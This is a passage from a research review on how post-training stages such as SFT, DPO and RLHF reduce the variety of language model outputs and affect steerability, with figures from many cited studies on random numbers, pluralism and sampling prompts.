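On MBPP, the average structural distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it hardly changed, falling from 0.59 to 0.53 for Think and staying at 0.59 for Instruct. This agrees with the embedding results, where most of the variety lost on HumanEval came from incorrect programs.

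The lost variety matters when someone asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think gained only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were nearly identical, though it also had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think without its reasoning. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's.

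### Counting the choices at each token

Embedding distance compares finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways a text could plausibly continue at each step, using what they call the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(entropy of the whole answer / number of tokens)

This is the entropy-based effective number, averaged over tokens. Small differences per token compound quickly over a text. Ten even choices between two tokens produce 1,024 equally likely texts, while ten 95/5 splits produce the equivalent of about seven.

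The researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The branching factor was two to five times lower in the assistants than in their base models. The gap was largest in the first few tokens, where the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2 in the most extreme cases. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

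The chat template may explain some of this gap, because it has a narrowing effect and the researchers used it only with the assistants.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base models and assistants. To find out why, Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the beginning of some answers with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Each token a model writes therefore seems to narrow what it writes next, whatever its training, so comparisons between models need to use the same position in the answer.

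Another experiment suggests that opening words account for much of the difference. A Llama 3 base model wrote most of each answer, but a smaller assistant model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor dropped after them. Post-training may work partly by teaching a model to start with words such as "Sure", after which even the base model's text is fairly predictable.

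### Why researchers blame different stages

SFT caused the largest loss in most of the training runs where researchers could compare every stage with the base model, but there are exceptions:

| Researchers | Model and task | Temperature | Measure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, summaries | 1.0 | Wording and embeddings | RLHF (base model not included) |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think 7B, 15 tasks | 0.6 | Embeddings | SFT |
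| Yang, Li and Holtzman | OLMo 2 7B, stories | 1.0 | Branching factor | SFT |
| Yang, Li and Holtzman | OLMo 2 13B, stories | 1.0 | Branching factor | DPO |

Some of the disagreement over which stage narrows models most comes from how the loss is calculated. If SFT halves a model's variety and DPO halves what remains, SFT removes 50% of the original variety and DPO only 25%, even though each had the same proportional effect. The choice of starting model matters for the same reason. Kirk and colleagues measured from the SFT model onward, so their results leave out any variety SFT had already removed.

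The data differ as well. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on text from other language models kept more of their output's breadth when that text came from several sources. This supports the explanation that Think lost so much breadth at SFT because its examples came from only two teacher models.

Even with similar training, the stage that narrows a model most can differ. SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, while in the 13-billion-parameter version SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Yang, Li and Holtzman conclude that the effect of each stage depends on the recipe and the size of the model. They also tested a separate public set of models, in which SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, each then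 lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers avoided part of the loss.

Researchers who measure different things may also be detecting different changes. If a stage teaches the model a standard opening phrase, the branching factor falls sharply while the content hardly changes. For stories, *Mind the Gap* found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) counted how many problems a model solved in at least one of several attempts. That number fell during SFT, even as accuracy on a single attempt improved, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore it. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) also found the collapse at SFT when the task was to pick a random number.

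Temperature can change the size of the gap too. On science exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, Yang, Li and Holtzman found a branching factor of 1.31 for the larger Llama 3 base model and 1.28 for its assistant version, a much smaller gap than the two- to fivefold difference they found elsewhere at a temperature of 1. Exam questions leave less room for variety than stories do, so temperature is only part of the reason. Temperature seems to have mattered less in the Olmo 3 experiments, where lowering it from the base model's recommended setting of 1 to 0.6 reduced that model's embedding distance by only 11%, compared with Think's 62% loss at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues made this check only for the base model, so it is still unknown how varied the finished assistants would be at a temperature of 1.

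## Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

In the Olmo 3 experiments, Karouzos and colleagues could tell whether a missing answer was a mistake or a good answer only on tasks where a program can check the result. A program can't check advice, opinions or stories in this way, so researchers need another way to judge whether a missing answer was good.

### Several views in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that post-training mostly removes unhelpful material and combines the rest into longer answers. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.5, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

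On the disputed topics, average helpfulness rose from 2.21 for the base model to 4.78 for the chat model, whose answers were about eleven times as long. The answers also became more alike, with the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rising from 0.17 to 0.36.

To find out what the chat model had left out, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the base model's answers to an open-ended question with the chat model's answer. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer's information the chat answer contained and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the chat answer were usually unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly contained information that the chat answer also had.

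GPT-4 also sorted the answers on disputed topics into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base answers took one side, while most chat answers presented both, and the chat model did this much more consistently across attempts. This is the move from distributional to Overton pluralism in the paper's title.

This is good evidence that a fall in variety can overstate what a reader loses. But GPT-4 rates whole answers. If a base answer states an unusual view in one clumsy sentence, GPT-4 may rate the answer unhelpful because of the writing, and the test then doesn't count losing that view as a loss. GPT-4 is also a post-trained assistant, so its ratings may favor the kind of answer the chat model gives.

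Another result from Lake and colleagues suggests that better answers didn't require all of the narrowing. They gave the base model a prompt with instructions and three example answers, without further training. On the disputed topics, this produced 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness but only 32% of its increase in overlap. On the open-ended questions, the figures were closer, at 68% and 57%. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted answers were shorter. The rest of the improvement may also be the hardest part to get without narrowing.

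An answer that presents both sides isn't always better. For example, one of the disputed questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both coverage, the share of people's actual views that an answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people support. If people hold five views on a question and an answer lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is only 50%. A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, even if nobody holds some of them.

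An answer can also mention every topic and still miss how people combine them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews together touched on 98% of the topics human reviewers raised. All the models covered a far smaller share of the reviewers' overall perspectives.

### Giving credit only for good answers

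Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combined variety and quality in one score. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models from each stage of post-training on 100 story prompts and 108 programming tasks. The programming tasks describe a program's input but leave its purpose open. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results.

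For stories, GPT-4.1 mini rated quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1, and each pair of stories received

score = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2. A pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.20. If a tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, a pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.6), or about 0.32. The tuned model scores higher even though its stories differ from one another half as much.

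The results follow this pattern. The table gives the change in variety as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups of models divided by the typical spread of their scores. Anything beyond 0.8 in either direction counts as large:

| Comparison | Programs, quality ignored | Programs, quality counted | Stories, quality ignored | Stories, quality counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
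| SFT to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Preference-tuned models produced much less varied outputs than base or SFT models when the measure ignored quality, but more varied outputs when it took quality into account. For programs, reinforcement learning had a larger gain over SFT (+2.49) than DPO did (+0.39), and DPO's gain could have been due to chance.

When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, those from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from SFT models. The preference-tuned models scored higher on overall diversity because they produced more valid programs.

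The formula for programs also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that writes the same working program 16 times and broken code 16 times scores about 0.52 out of 1, even though it has produced only one distinct working program. The story formula doesn't have this problem, because any pair that includes a worthless story scores zero.

Whether quality should count this heavily depends on who has to deal with the bad answers. Someone who reads one or two answers needs them to be good. A company that generates thousands of programs can discard the broken ones automatically, so it may care more about the variety of those that remain.

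### When no answer is better than another

Removing bad answers can't explain a loss of variety when every answer is equally good, as when someone asks for a random number from 0 to 10.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) repeated this request to the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions until each had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were the most evenly spread, though 7 was already the most common. The post-trained versions' answers deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much or more, and Meta's own version answered 7 most of the time.

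When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the numbers' overall frequencies became more even, but the post-trained versions avoided repeats. They most often produced a sequence with no repeated number, which true random draws produce only about once in 650 attempts. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as true random draws do.

Unpredictability has practical value in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that could read their probabilities and countered the most likely move. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models:

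| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses | Hide-and-seek, rounds in which the program found the model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 14% |
| Base model | −15 points | 25% |
| SFT | −21 points | 47% |
| SFT and DPO | −34 points | 65% |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −34 points | 67% |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50 points | 69% |

No human opponent could read a model's probabilities, so real losses would be smaller. The ranking of the models is still informative. SFT alone did limited damage in rock-paper-scissors, and the versions with preference training did worse in both games.

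*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) is a more exact test because it calculates the probability a model gives to each number instead of counting samples. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, the post-trained model spread its probability less evenly. For numbers from 1 to 30, the paper measured the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. In the pair that changed least, post-training raised this share from 15% to 26%. The largest increase was from 14% to 97%, in Gemma 3 4B, which answered 17 almost every time after post-training.

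The number a post-trained model favoured was often not one its base model had favoured. Gemma's base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share. Qwen3-1.7B's base model favoured 17, but after post-training the model answered 15 more than 99% of the time. Amplifying the base model's preferences can't produce these results on its own, so the training examples or the training process must have changed which number was most likely. Part of the difference could also come from the prompts, because the post-trained models answered inside the chat template while the base models completed a short list of examples.

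Large commercial models have the same difficulty with more complicated random processes. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 problems, such as predicting how many of six components will fail given each one's chance of failing. Each model answered every problem 100 times, and a statistical test checked whether its answers could have come from the correct distribution. A true random generator passes every problem. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, and the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33%. Almost any single answer looked plausible, and the failure was visible only when a model's answers to the same problem were examined together.

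This benchmark doesn't clearly show that post-training is to blame. Abaskohi and colleagues report that post-training slightly improved the scores of three small models, but other figures in their paper suggest that it lowered the scores of two of them. For example, Qwen3.5-2B passed 16.6% of the text and code problems as a base model and about 13.3% after post-training. Base models also gave some impossible values, and post-training made these rarer.

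A developer who needs random numbers can use an ordinary random-number generator, as West and Potts acknowledge. These tests matter more as evidence that post-training can make a model's answers less varied even when that improves nothing.

### Simulating a population

Researchers who use models in place of survey participants also need varied answers, but the variation has to reflect differences between people rather than one person's inconsistency. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) separate the two in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. In an earlier experiment, people picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and later picked again. If one person chooses yellow for "optimism" both times and another chooses blue both times, they have different associations. If both pick at random each time, their answers vary just as much, but the variation doesn't reflect what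 either person associates with the word.

The researchers scored each word by the gap between these two kinds of variation. People's average score was 15.82. Murthy and colleagues then used each of several 7-billion-parameter models to simulate 150 people, for instance by describing a different person in each prompt. No model came close to the human score.

Preference training lowered the score further, but only by about 0.5, or 3% of the human figure. Most of the shortfall was already present in the models without preference training. The comparison does not measure SFT's effect, because nearly all of those models had been through SFT. The one true base model gave too many invalid answers to be included.

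In their other task, Murthy and colleagues had models judge which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, and estimated the chance that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, the estimate was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models scored lower on both, and the simulated populations generally disagreed no more about politicians than about animals. Preference training lowered the estimate by about eight percentage points, a larger loss than in the colour task. But the pairs of models often also differed in their SFT data, so preference training may not have caused all of the loss.

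A researcher who uses a model to simulate people can tolerate some lost variety when estimating their average answer, but not when estimating how many hold an unpopular view. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites one study in which simulated participants matched people's average answers but varied too little, and another in which models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

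### Ten answers to an ordinary request

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested more typical requests than those for random numbers or simulated survey participants. They used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 100 that they wrote, and drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names didn't count. The researchers trained a classifier on their own judgements to apply this standard, and it matched their judgements on 79% of test pairs.

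GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that the paper prints. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. They all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

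NoveltyBench has a score for quality as well. It assumes that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In NoveltyBench, the small Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many of them were poor, which fits the quality-control argument. The small Gemma model still scored higher than the large one when quality was included. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models scored somewhat higher when quality counted, so the result depends on how the score is built. NoveltyBench used a reward model to judge quality, and reward models may themselves favour typical answers.

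Some newer models do little better. Abaskohi and colleagues list NoveltyBench results for several, including 3.7 different answers for Nemotron 3 Super, 3.2 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 2.9 for Qwen3.5-35B.

Zhang and colleagues found that assistants repeat themselves, but they didn't test base models, so they can't attribute the repetition to post-training. They also didn't establish how often users want variety. A person asked repeatedly to name a car would give the same answer each time, and a user may reasonably expect an assistant to be equally consistent.

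### One reader and a thousand readers

Most of these results are compatible, because Lake and colleagues measured what one reader learns from one answer, while the tests of games and simulated populations measured the whole set of answers. A model can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

The evidence conflicts more directly on creative writing. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models did better on stories, while West and Potts found the base model more creative in a small test with poems. West and Potts compared 15 poems on each of four everyday topics, five from each of three models. On every topic, human judges ranked one of the base model's poems as the most original, but they never ranked one as the most pleasant. They liked one of its poems best overall on one topic, although its typical poem ranked 10th or 11th out of 15 for overall preference.

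Differences in scoring explain much of this disagreement. A contest counts only a model's best poem, while every bad piece lowers the story score. A poet looking for one striking idea among twenty drafts might prefer the base model, but someone who wants a pleasant verse on the first try would not.

For political questions, replacing several one-sided answers with one broad answer is often worthwhile. Suppose a thousand people ask about a disputed policy, and a base model argues for it half the time and against it the other half. Each person reads one side. If a chat model gives everyone both sides, each person is better informed, but they all read the arguments in much the same order and with the same emphasis. If 3% of the base model's answers would have mentioned a third position, about 30 of the thousand people would have read about it, but none will if the chat model's answer omits it.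 Asking another company's model may not help if it has learned the same answer.

The exchange also works for short suggestions, because an assistant can list five cars or ten names for a horse, but it doesn't work for a story, which can have only one plot. If a thousand parents ask for a bedtime story and the model always picks the same plot, none of them gets any of the other good ones.

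## Whether asking for something unusual brings it back

A parent who is tired of the model's usual bedtime story can ask for a different one. OpenAI defends defaults by saying that users can override them this way. This defence holds if users can still steer the model after training has narrowed its default answers, and if they know what to ask for.

### Training models towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether models become harder to steer as their default answers become less varied. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values. One question is whether to fix a travel itinerary in advance or leave it open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The questions cover six such dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and deference to leaders versus an equal say.

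For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, so each model had twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, RLHF on Llama, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept about half the questions out of training, including all those about work and family. To measure steerability, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow that principle even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both sides.

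The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided so that they could attribute any loss to it. Developers of real assistants combine many aims and values, so these experiments show what one-sided training can do but don't measure how steerable any product is.

The table shows the averages for Llama on questions it had not trained on. The last column comes from a second round of training, in which the model only practised recognising which answer expresses which side:

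| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised questions | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in the model's own words (4 = neutral, 7 = fully on the trained side) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Following instructions in its own words (4 = ignored, 7 = fully followed) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

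After one-sided SFT, the model chose the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt asked for. It lost most of its ability to follow the prompt early in training, with only 27% of questions still steerable after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The results were nearly the same for work and family questions, so the model had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words, as it would for most users. When told to take the side that training had opposed, the final model still argued for it, but less strongly, scoring 5.1 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.3 before training. All the training had used multiple-choice questions, so the fall to 0.9% partly reflects a habit the model learned for that format.

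With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting of the KL penalty (β), but the model stayed much more steerable when the penalty was strong. More than 80% of questions were still steerable at β = 2, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still depart from it on request, as OpenAI's defence assumes. But developers usually set β much closer to 0.05 than to 2.

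In the RLHF runs, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% to 92% as the penalty β fell from 0.2 to 0.001. At the weakest penalty, a 75/25 split among the simulated raters had the same effect as unanimity (93%), and a 55/45 split brought the share to 70%. The reward models trained on the 75/25 split scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, so most of the disagreement had disappeared before the language model's training began.

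Steerability in free-form answers followed the penalty less closely. It fell in every RLHF run, but it ended lower at β = 0.1 (4.3) than at β = 0.001 (5.4). I wouldn't conclude much from that order, because the judge model rejected about a third of the answers as malformed at both settings, and each setting had only one run per dimension and side.

### Can't or won't

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell and gives its trained answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To distinguish the two, they showed the model the same question and description of a side, but asked only which answer expressed that side. They counted a question as recognised if the model got both sides right.

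Recognition fell along with steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. The final Llama models recognised 11% of questions and followed instructions on 0.9%, so "won't" failures, where recognition succeeded but the model didn't follow the instruction, were only about a tenth of all questions. Recognition training then brought steerability back above its starting level, while the default mostly stayed where one-sided training had put it. A developer could therefore repair steerability while keeping a chosen default.

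But "can't" seems too strong for most of these failures. The same models could still argue for the opposing side in their own words, and recognition came back after a few updates, which would be surprising if they had lost the knowledge. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded almost identically, and the researchers acknowledge that practice on one may carry over to the other just because the tasks are so similar.

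A second experiment, with real survey questions from the Pew Research Center, gives another reason for caution. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before any one-sided training, Llama gave the liberal position on 82% of the unseen questions, and only 46% were steerable. It recognised just 13%, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing each side's position at random. One-sided SFT then lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. If models became hard to steer because they lost recognition, steerability should not have fallen while recognition rose. Recognition training still helped, raising steerability to 66% and leaving the default at 90%.

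That 46% also shows that a model can be hard to steer on politics even when nobody set out to make it one-sided. In broader evidence from released models, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models struggle to adapt to information in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues cite it as showing that these models are less steerable than their base models across many tasks. In these tests, a model typically sees a few examples, such as one person's earlier answers, and has to continue in the same way. Base models have an advantage because continuing a text is all they learned to do. An assistant's task is easier when a user states a view outright.

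### Asking for a mix

A user can also ask for variety directly, without naming one alternative. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. They sent the request 200 times at a temperature of 1, and the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B.

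So the model responded to the instruction, but it always gave the answer that the instruction made most likely. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o always answered 1, which obeyed the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the even split between 1 and 5. Post-training mostly rewards answers one at a time, and one answer is enough to obey "never 2" but not "half the time".

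Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. On some of these prompts, the model's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. At a temperature of 2, the maximum OpenAI's interface allows, odds of 1.2 million to one fall only to about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

Requests for random numbers gave similar results. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls. Newer models differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls and produced 59 different numbers. A true random generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 calls.

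To find out how much of this comes from post-training, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions on five target distributions. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, so always answering A when the target is 70/30 gives an error of 0.30. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. On at least one target, the 70/30 split, the Llama assistant did better than its base model. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both uneven five-way targets.

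In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage:

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After SFT | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.44 |

More training doesn't have this effect by itself. A version of the Qwen base model trained on trillions of further tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the original's 0.20. The researchers also added varying amounts of the difference between a base model's weights and its tuned version's weights to the base model. The error rose with the amount added, and was higher still at 125% of the difference. These results are good evidence that instruction training causes the problem, but the stages build on one another, so the table can't show what each would do alone.

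### Describing an answer without being able to give it

The same models can state a distribution that their individual answers don't follow. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 sample answers, the average error was 0.03. When they asked for one answer at a time, it was 0.43 to 0.52 across eight prompting methods, which included giving examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and telling the model about its bias. Stating the distribution was easy here because the prompt already contained it.

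Survey questions are a harder test, since the model needs accurate information about how people answer. For 100 questions from Pew surveys, the researchers had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 people with given demographic traits and pooled the answers. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real results. Asking GPT-4o once for the distribution of Americans' answers, with no simulated people, gave an error of 0.22. Matching the simulated people to the actual respondents didn't help the first method (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where the single request did worst, its error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

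Part of the reason was that GPT-4o's answers varied too little. When the researchers asked it the same question 50 times as the same simulated person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Each simulated person was defined by only six traits, such as age, income and party, and real people who share all six still disagree with one another, even though any one of them might answer consistently.

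Small models are also better at describing distributions than at sampling from them. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. For five common families of distribution, it could name the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. The best fix that needed no training removed only 19% of the sampling error.

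Varying the prompt helped more. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the survey questions from one call to the next, the error for the simulated people fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. For open-ended questions, such as what the country's most important problem is, rewording multiplied the entropy-based effective number of answers from four smaller models by about 2.7 on average. Real users naturally word their questions differently, so tests that repeat one exact prompt probably underestimate the variety a large group of users gets. That variety depends on how people phrase a question, though, rather than on what they want.

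### Asking for several answers at once

Models describe variety better than they produce it, so a user can ask a model to describe the range of possible responses. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, is named after a prompt that does this. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee repeats the same joke. When the prompt instead asks for five responses with their corresponding probabilities, the model gives five different jokes, each with a probability.

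Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts having different most likely replies. The most likely reply to a request for a joke is one familiar joke. A request for a set of jokes with probabilities calls for several, so even a model that always gives its most likely reply has to produce more than one. The researchers argue that this set approximates the range of answers the model learned in base training.

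They tested the prompt on models from several companies, collecting 30 poems, stories or jokes for each topic. The scores are embedding distances on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for probabilities raised variety 1.6- to 2.1-fold over asking for one answer at a time. In another comparison, it recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. Users can also ask for answers below a probability threshold, and lower thresholds produce more varied answers.

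Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers, even without probabilities. A plain list achieved 89% of the improvement for jokes and about 60–65% for stories and poems. Human judges saw a bigger difference between lists with and without probabilities for stories and poems than for jokes. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, they rated plain lists at 2.93 and lists with probabilities at 3.01.

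*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main experiments because it did no better than a plain request for all the answers. The results in its appendix are more mixed. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities as well lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 90% to 84% in one version of the prompt, but raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage from 72% to 79% in another.

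The poem, story and joke scores are also weak evidence of whether two people who send the same prompt get different lists, because the 30 answers came from six lists of five. Even if all six lists had been identical, only 17% of the pairs of answers would have been exact repeats, and the score would still have looked high. Jang and colleagues found something close to this in their lists of 20 sample answers, where the items came in almost the same order every time. A list gives each reader more choice, but different readers may still get the same list.

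Asking for several answers at once made the writing somewhat worse, especially in smaller models, although larger models avoided this when asked to reason first. Quality also dropped when the researchers asked for too many answers in one reply, so they settled on five.

Asking a model for answers with probabilities doesn't recover all the variety that post-training removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of the base model's layers in assistant models. Given the same request, the altered models produced more varied answers than the unaltered ones in all three model families, with little loss of accuracy.

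The probabilities a model states may also reflect the model more than the people whose choices it is estimating. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open models state how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices stabilised after a few repetitions, but Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most popular destinations less than 13% of the time. Switching models changed the distribution more than changing the traveller or the wording did.

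When someone needs a single answer, a program can draw one from the list. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one speaker asks another to donate to a children's charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and a program picked one. The donations came closer to those in real conversations, and GPT-4.1 with this method did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real dialogues. Ordinary chat products leave the choice to the user, who will probably pick the answer that looks best, which will often be the familiar one.

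### When the conversation has set a pattern

A user who asks for something out of the ordinary usually wants it for the whole conversation, so the model has to keep following the instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested 13 models on instructions that conflicted with the conversation so far. In one test, a user asks the assistant to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted between one and 50 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU", and checked what it said next.

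Obedience ranged from 1% for a large Qwen model to 99% for Llama 3.3, averaged over the fixed-phrase tests and all conversation lengths. Three contrary replies lowered obedience to 50% or less in seven of the 13 models. General ability didn't predict which models would keep obeying.

Tasks closer to real use, such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French, had a narrower range (4% to 70%) and a higher average (43%, compared with 27%). Follow-up tests on three models suggest that this is because the replies were more varied. A model copies a phrase repeated word for word more readily than it copies a style.

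Whether models dropped unusual instructions sooner depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to statements that were true or agreed with its training, such as "I love being helpful", 87% of the time, and to their opposites only 6% of the time. Most models showed a much smaller gap. When models had to work a liking or disliking for being helpful into longer answers, Claude's gap almost vanished, and several models kept to the disliking more often.

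Reasoning before answering raised obedience on the more realistic tasks from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4, an open model. Among the training stages compared in an OLMo model, DPO improved obedience the most. So the same kind of training that makes a model's default answers more alike can also make it better at following instructions.

Camassa and Shiller describe their setting as artificial. The contrary replies were not the model's own and didn't represent what most people prefer, so the experiment doesn't directly test a user's wish against a default. It is relevant because every reply becomes part of the text the model reads next. If an assistant returns to its usual style once and the user doesn't object, the conversation then contains an example of that style. A real user could repeat the instruction or start a new chat.

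### Knowing what to ask for

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the request. Dierking and colleagues wrote out the opposing principle in full, and they point out that in most real use nobody tells the model which principle applies. A vegan knows to ask for a vegan recipe, but someone in a city debating car-free streets can ask for the case for exemptions only if they have heard that exemptions are possible.

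Users who know only that they don't want the usual answer can ask the model to avoid it, but the model may then give another common answer. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. If many users ask for "something less obvious", a good share of them may get the same answer.

Asking for five answers with probabilities requires less knowledge than asking for a particular one, because the user doesn't have to name any of them. But the user still has to suspect that the first answer was one of several, and a fluent, confident reply gives little reason for suspicion. A list of five may also leave out an uncommon position.

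## Whose views and styles become the default, and what happens to users' own writing

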